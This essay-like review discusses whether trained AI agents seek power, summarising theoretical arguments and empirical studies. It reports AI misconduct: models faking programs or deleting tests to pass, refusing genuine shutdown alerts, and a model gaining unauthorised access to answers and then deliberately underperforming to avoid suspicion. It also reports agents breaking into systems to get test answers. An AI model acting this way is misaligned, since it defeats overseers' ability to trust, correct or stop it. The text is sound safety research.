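An agent that increases one person's power can also reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in grid worlds with a user and a bystander. They measured a person's power by how strongly that person's actions affected what happened next, and compared each trained assistant with one that acted at random. When the assistant maximised the user's power, the bystander lost power in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner by a box,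 because the user never needed to go there. The second case counts as a loss only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, so the percentages depend partly on that comparison.

More ability did not always make matters worse. When assistants could freeze the bystander, one that tried to infer the user's goal reduced the bystander's power in 96% of layouts, while one that maximised the user's power did so in 27%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, whereas the power-maximising one already modelled the bystander as moving at random.

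Rewarding the combined power of both people increased the bystander's power in 52% of the 106 layouts where an assistant devoted to the user had harmed the bystander. It made no significant difference in the rest, and the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues point out that nobody knows the right weights, and that the assistant needs to know what each bystander can do. Heitzig and Potham's reward would count everyone in the agent's model of the world. For the server agent, that model would have to include the other departments, the customers and anyone else who might one day need the machines. The agent would have no reason to protect the power of anyone its designers left out.

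## Whether the argument applies to trained systems

The server agent exploits every gap in its penalties because the example defines it as a maximiser of its reward. Real agents are neural networks that companies have trained, and researchers disagree about whether such networks pursue reward, or any other goal, so single-mindedly. The argument from a faulty reward to an agent with unwanted control has five premises:

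1. The reward that designers write or learn favours gaining more control than the task requires.
2. An agent that pursued this reward would try to gain that control, even after weighing the costs and the risk of failure.
3. Training produces agents that pursue the reward, or some other goal that control would serve.
4. These agents do so even when they know that their designers meant something else.
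5. The designers' penalties and other safeguards leave open at least one route to power that the agent can find and use.

If all five premises hold for some agent, it will try to gain control that nobody meant it to have, and it will have a way to succeed. Moderate doubts about each premise matter, because someone who gives each one a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only about 33%.

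Thorstad sets out a longer version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It begins with the claims that powerful agents will be feasible by 2070 and that people will have strong incentives to build them, and it ends with the disempowerment of humanity as a whole. A company that runs a server agent would have a problem well before all of humanity was disempowered.

### Designers choose rewards on purpose

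The theorems on power count how many rearrangements of a reward function favour keeping options open. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that such a count describes what might happen if nobody used judgement in designing an agent. At most, this shows that designers should use some judgement. Anyone who thinks designers will still choose badly has to argue for that separately.

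Thorstad's later paper illustrates the objection with a person who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values, and 18 of them make some crime the best option. But the longer list of crimes doesn't make the person any more likely to commit one, because upbringing and character did not set the person's values at random. A careful training process doesn't set a system's values at random either.

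This is a good objection to treating the count as a forecast, but the first premise doesn't need random rewards. The server agent's designers chose its reward deliberately and sensibly, and a second machine still raises the agent's return. In the MACHIAVELLI text games, agents trained to score the games' own points gained much more power than an agent choosing at random. Many of the rewards that designers deliberately choose favour gaining control, because designers want agents that get a lot done and control helps with that.

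The premise is weaker for short, narrow tasks. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

### Power that is useful but not worth seeking

Power may be useful to an agent that would still do better not to seek it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one because the attempt takes years and will probably fail. Claims that an agent "will be incentivised" to gain power can mean either that power would be useful to it or that seeking power would be rational. Only the second meaning lets us predict the agent's behaviour, and it is much harder to establish.

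Gallow works out what one could predict about a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more actions, some biases appear. One is towards actions with more certain results. If an action leads to outcome i with probability pᵢ, and the agent's desires for the outcomes are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then the expected value of the action to the agent has a standard deviation of

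σ√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

The standard deviation of an action's expected utility is σ if its result is certain, and 0.71σ if a coin toss decides between two results. The more certain action is therefore more likely to be the agent's favourite, and also more likely to be its least favourite. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's three-action examples, the agent's chances of choosing each action are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

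Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose a different prize is available on each of five days, and taking one ends the game. If the agent's desires for the prizes are independent and have the same distribution, the first prize is its favourite only one time in five, so it usually waits. By a similar calculation, the agent is biased towards keeping its present desires. In a simple case, it can keep them and later choose between A and B, or change them in a way that leads it to choose A. Keeping them allows two of the three possible outcomes, so the agent keeps them two times in three.

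But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. For example, suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death, and face the same choice again if it survives. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further and denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

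These results depend on what the random desires are about. Gallow's agent can care about every detail of how events unfold, including whether it took a break to gather resources. The tendency to survive in the power theorems also disappears when rewards can depend on an agent's complete history. A trained agent is more likely to care about a few features of the world, such as finished jobs. In that case, Gallow's random desires are no better a guide to the agent than random rearrangements of a reward function.

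*The Veto Variable* replies with an argument that doesn't depend on how common different goals are. An agent whose goal takes time will achieve less of it if it is shut down early, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. But the paper concedes that we can't predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

Steady work returns 10 points for the server agent, and a second machine returns 18. Suppose the staff switch the agent off at once if they catch it obtaining the machine, leaving it with nothing. The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10/18, or 56%. The agent will accept more risk when it can gain more power. If it could obtain nine more machines, for a return of 90 points, it would need only an 11% chance of success.

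The philosopher Christian Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. On Tarsney's account, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider set of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and more, a random goal is more likely to favour the first position. Almost every goal favours the first position if it offers an improvement on every possible plan, as extra money or computing power might.

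Real choices seldom have this form, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect will want protection against the few bad ones, whereas an agent that is hard to please will want a better chance of the few outcomes it likes. We can't say which abilities an agent will seek without knowing which kind it is. The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. It would attract nearly any agent whose prospects were not already very good, unless the agent had to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. But if future agents live in a world of many rivals, where a bid for power is risky and rules out other things they want, Tarsney thinks we may be able to infer little about their behaviour from the usefulness of power.

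Even an agent that seeks power need not seek enough to cause a catastrophe. In Thorstad's example, an agent that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. To disempower humanity, it would have to give far too little weight to people's loss of control, or value something else so highly that it outweighed that loss. The arguments for power-seeking do not establish either condition. This is a strong reply to the claim that catastrophe is the default result of building advanced agents. It is less reassuring for the server agent's owners, because an agent does not need such extreme values to rent a machine without permission.

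### Reward as a training signal

The argument so far assumes that an agent pursues its reward. Turner's theorems concern such agents, but in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that trained networks generally do not pursue reward.

The argument begins with what reward does during training. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest training algorithms, the network acts, the program adds up the rewards that follow, and then it adjusts the network:

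change in weights = α × G × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability the network gives action a in state s, and ∇ stands for the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. G is the return, and α sets the step size. A high return makes the action more likely. The reward is a multiplier in this formula, and the network need not represent it or have it as a goal. A network rewarded for finishing jobs may develop the goal of finishing jobs, or of keeping queues short, or it may have only a set of habits that finish jobs.

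Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If eating pizza earned it reward, such an agent would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward without eating it. In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay concerns methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment. A program that searches possible futures for the one with the most reward is a different case. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of algorithms.

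If Turner is right, the danger remains, because an agent with some other unintended goal could also find control useful. But a penalty would work differently. The server agent in the earlier examples calculates that renting a machine avoids the penalty on buying one. A trained network that loses points for buying machines becomes less likely to buy them, and what else it learns depends on how it generalises. It might learn not to acquire extra machines at all, in which case the designer would not have to list every route. Or it might learn only to avoid purchases that someone would notice.

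### Evidence of reward-seeking

Behaviour during training can't show whether a model aims to do what its developers intend or only what earns a high score, because both aims usually lead to the same actions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its work) and changes its behaviour based on what it believes the grader rewards.

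The researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, not how any model had responded, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers chose training over the simpler method of stating the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and choose whatever the tester seems to want.

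The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. They tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
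| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and raised them nearly 70-fold in the late version. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it thought honesty would score well, so it was not simply more dishonest.

The same trend appeared with harmless choices of programming style. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training went on, while comparisons that left the grader out, such as users against leadership, changed little. The researchers also checked the method on three models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. In short programming tasks, it correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please.

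The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and the researchers can't rule out that something about the documents favoured one party. The results also don't describe released models, which go through safety training. They do show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks earns reward. This is consistent with Turner's argument but wouldn't be expected from it.

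One proposed cause of reward-seeking is variety in training. Working out what the grader rewards can help on every kind of task, while a habit suited to one kind earns reward only there. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. When initial probability and diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, a nearly straight line separates the cases where it dominates from those where it does not. Developers could not easily give up varied training, because it makes models useful for more kinds of work.

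A reward-seeking server agent would respect a penalty on renting machines as long as it believed a grader would notice. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model has nothing to guide it towards its developers' intentions when no grader is present. Further training against bad behaviour might teach it only which situations people check.

### Models that know what was meant

Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours in order to run medical trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the same single aim. It refused to consider giving people tumours and replied that its goal would be to reduce suffering and save lives. Thorstad concludes that language models are much less prone than earlier systems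 to exploit a badly worded goal, because they understand what people mean.

Thorstad also describes a "wise fool problem" in arguments about catastrophe. The agent in these arguments is wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to grasp the reasons against doing so. A model that has learned from most of what people have written is unlikely to be foolish in this way.

This makes crude misreadings like the one in Russell's story unlikely, at least for language models. However, Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o tested what a model says about a monstrous plan when asked directly, and nobody asks the server agent such a question while it drafts a purchase request. The model that opened a colleague's file of protein designs had just written that it should not, so it had not misunderstood. Højmark and colleagues give a simpler case from o3's training, in which a user asked for an odd number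 but other text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model considered the user's request, explicitly set it aside and tried to satisfy the grader.

Understanding still helps a great deal when training has also taught a model to act on it. A two-word reminder nearly eliminated GPT-6 Astra's cheating, but no such reminder could have made the boat in CoastRunners head for the finish. The fourth premise is therefore true of some models in some situations, and whether it holds depends more on how a company trains its model than on how much the model knows.

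### Whether the safeguards have lasting gaps

Thorstad requires an argument for catastrophe to show that its threats are durable, because a danger that designers can easily fix is not serious. As one possible fix, Thorstad suggests replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that most reward functions would favour if it were big enough. Either this solves the problem easily, or a sophisticated agent would see that the states are all much alike, in which case counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

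The second alternative is surely correct, since a server agent rewarded for finished jobs would stay out of Dreamland, where it could finish none. But the case for the fifth premise rests on the gaps that designers leave in lists of penalties and on the helper program that defeats a penalty on power, and the Dreamland example resolves neither problem. Thorstad's demand for durability is more persuasive where a company controls what the agent can reach. Whatever the server agent has learned to pursue, it can't buy machines if it has no purchasing account and no one who would act for it.

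### A direct test of power-seeking

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested models in a job much like the server agent's. A model administered a Linux computer in a sealed test environment and worked through ten tasks in a row. The researchers chose tasks in which extra control would be useful but unnecessary. For example, when asked to create an account that can only read the system's logs, a power-seeking model would also give itself permanent administrator rights. Each of seven models went through the sequence ten times in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

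Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models, judged every task, including its own, and flagged 51 for power-seeking. People reviewed these and agreed with 40. The table gives each model's power-seeking rate, corrected for such errors, and its uncorrected rate of specification gaming.

| Model | Power-seeking | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 8.4% |
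| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 2.7% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0.5% |

Six of the seven models gamed their tasks more often than they sought power. When GPT-5 mini could not build a piece of database software, it read the test file and wrote a fake program that gave the expected answers. GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to set up a server and then deleted the test. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose high power-seeking rate was partly due to confusion. It treated the list of coming tasks as permission to start on them, and guessed from their names what they required.

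The four conditions came from including or omitting each of two messages in the instructions. One warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, and the other said that someone would review its work for shortcuts. If models sought power to protect themselves, the threat should have increased the share of tasks the judge flagged, but that share was 2.0% with neither message and 1.0% with the threat alone. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat by returning to repair earlier failures when its pass rate fell to 69%, and it openly stated why.

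These rates are strong evidence against the idea that current models grab control whenever they can. Still, an agent that does 100 tasks a day and oversteps in 1% of them does so about once a day. Grok 4 Fast did so in none of its 400 tasks, but a model with a true rate of 0.7% would have about a 6% chance of the same result. Power-seeking was also more common in longer tasks. The rate was 8.7% in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% in those that took five or fewer, although Gemini's confusion may explain some of the difference.

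Other choices probably lowered the rates. Azarm and colleagues told the judge to ignore unneeded administrator rights where using them was standard practice. They also counted refusals to abandon a task separately from the power-seeking score, although they define power-seeking to include resisting termination and evading oversight. In some runs, the model received a security alert, with the correct code, telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts and argued that someone had stolen the code. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for a signed message, which the system could not provide.

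The models' refusals may have been reasonable, because an agent that obeys every urgent message is easy to deceive. But staff who needed to stop the server agent would face the same refusal whether it resulted from caution or from a goal of continuing. A channel that the agent can always recognise as genuine would help when the cause is caution.

The test also gave the models little to gain from seeking power. The ten tasks were too short for an extra machine or a hidden account to become useful, and the argument for seeking power depends on a long future. The models tested are also older than those in use in December 2026, some of which work on tasks for a day or more.

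### From cheating to other misconduct

Specification gaming might matter for power even when the gaming itself is harmless. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat in training. According to Højmark and colleagues, who cite the study, such training made models misbehave more in situations unlike those where they had learned to cheat. They attribute this to the models coming to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

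Højmark and colleagues found support for this in a version of OpenAI's openly available model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat. Changing what the model believed about the grader shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

If cheating spreads in this way, a designer who lets a harmless exploit through in training may be teaching the model to use other exploits too. One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit the exploit, so a model that uses it is still following instructions. Højmark and colleagues note that models trained this way can still generalise badly.

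Some incidents connect gaming with power more directly. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". OpenAI published several cases of misbehaving agents in 2026, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems that July were looking for the answers to a test.

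In both break-ins, the agents gained unauthorised access because it would help them score well. This is a small-scale example of the pattern Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The break-ins are weaker evidence that agents will try to keep control over the long term, since access to a set of answers is useful only until the test is over. They also can't show how common such behaviour is, because companies do not publish the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.
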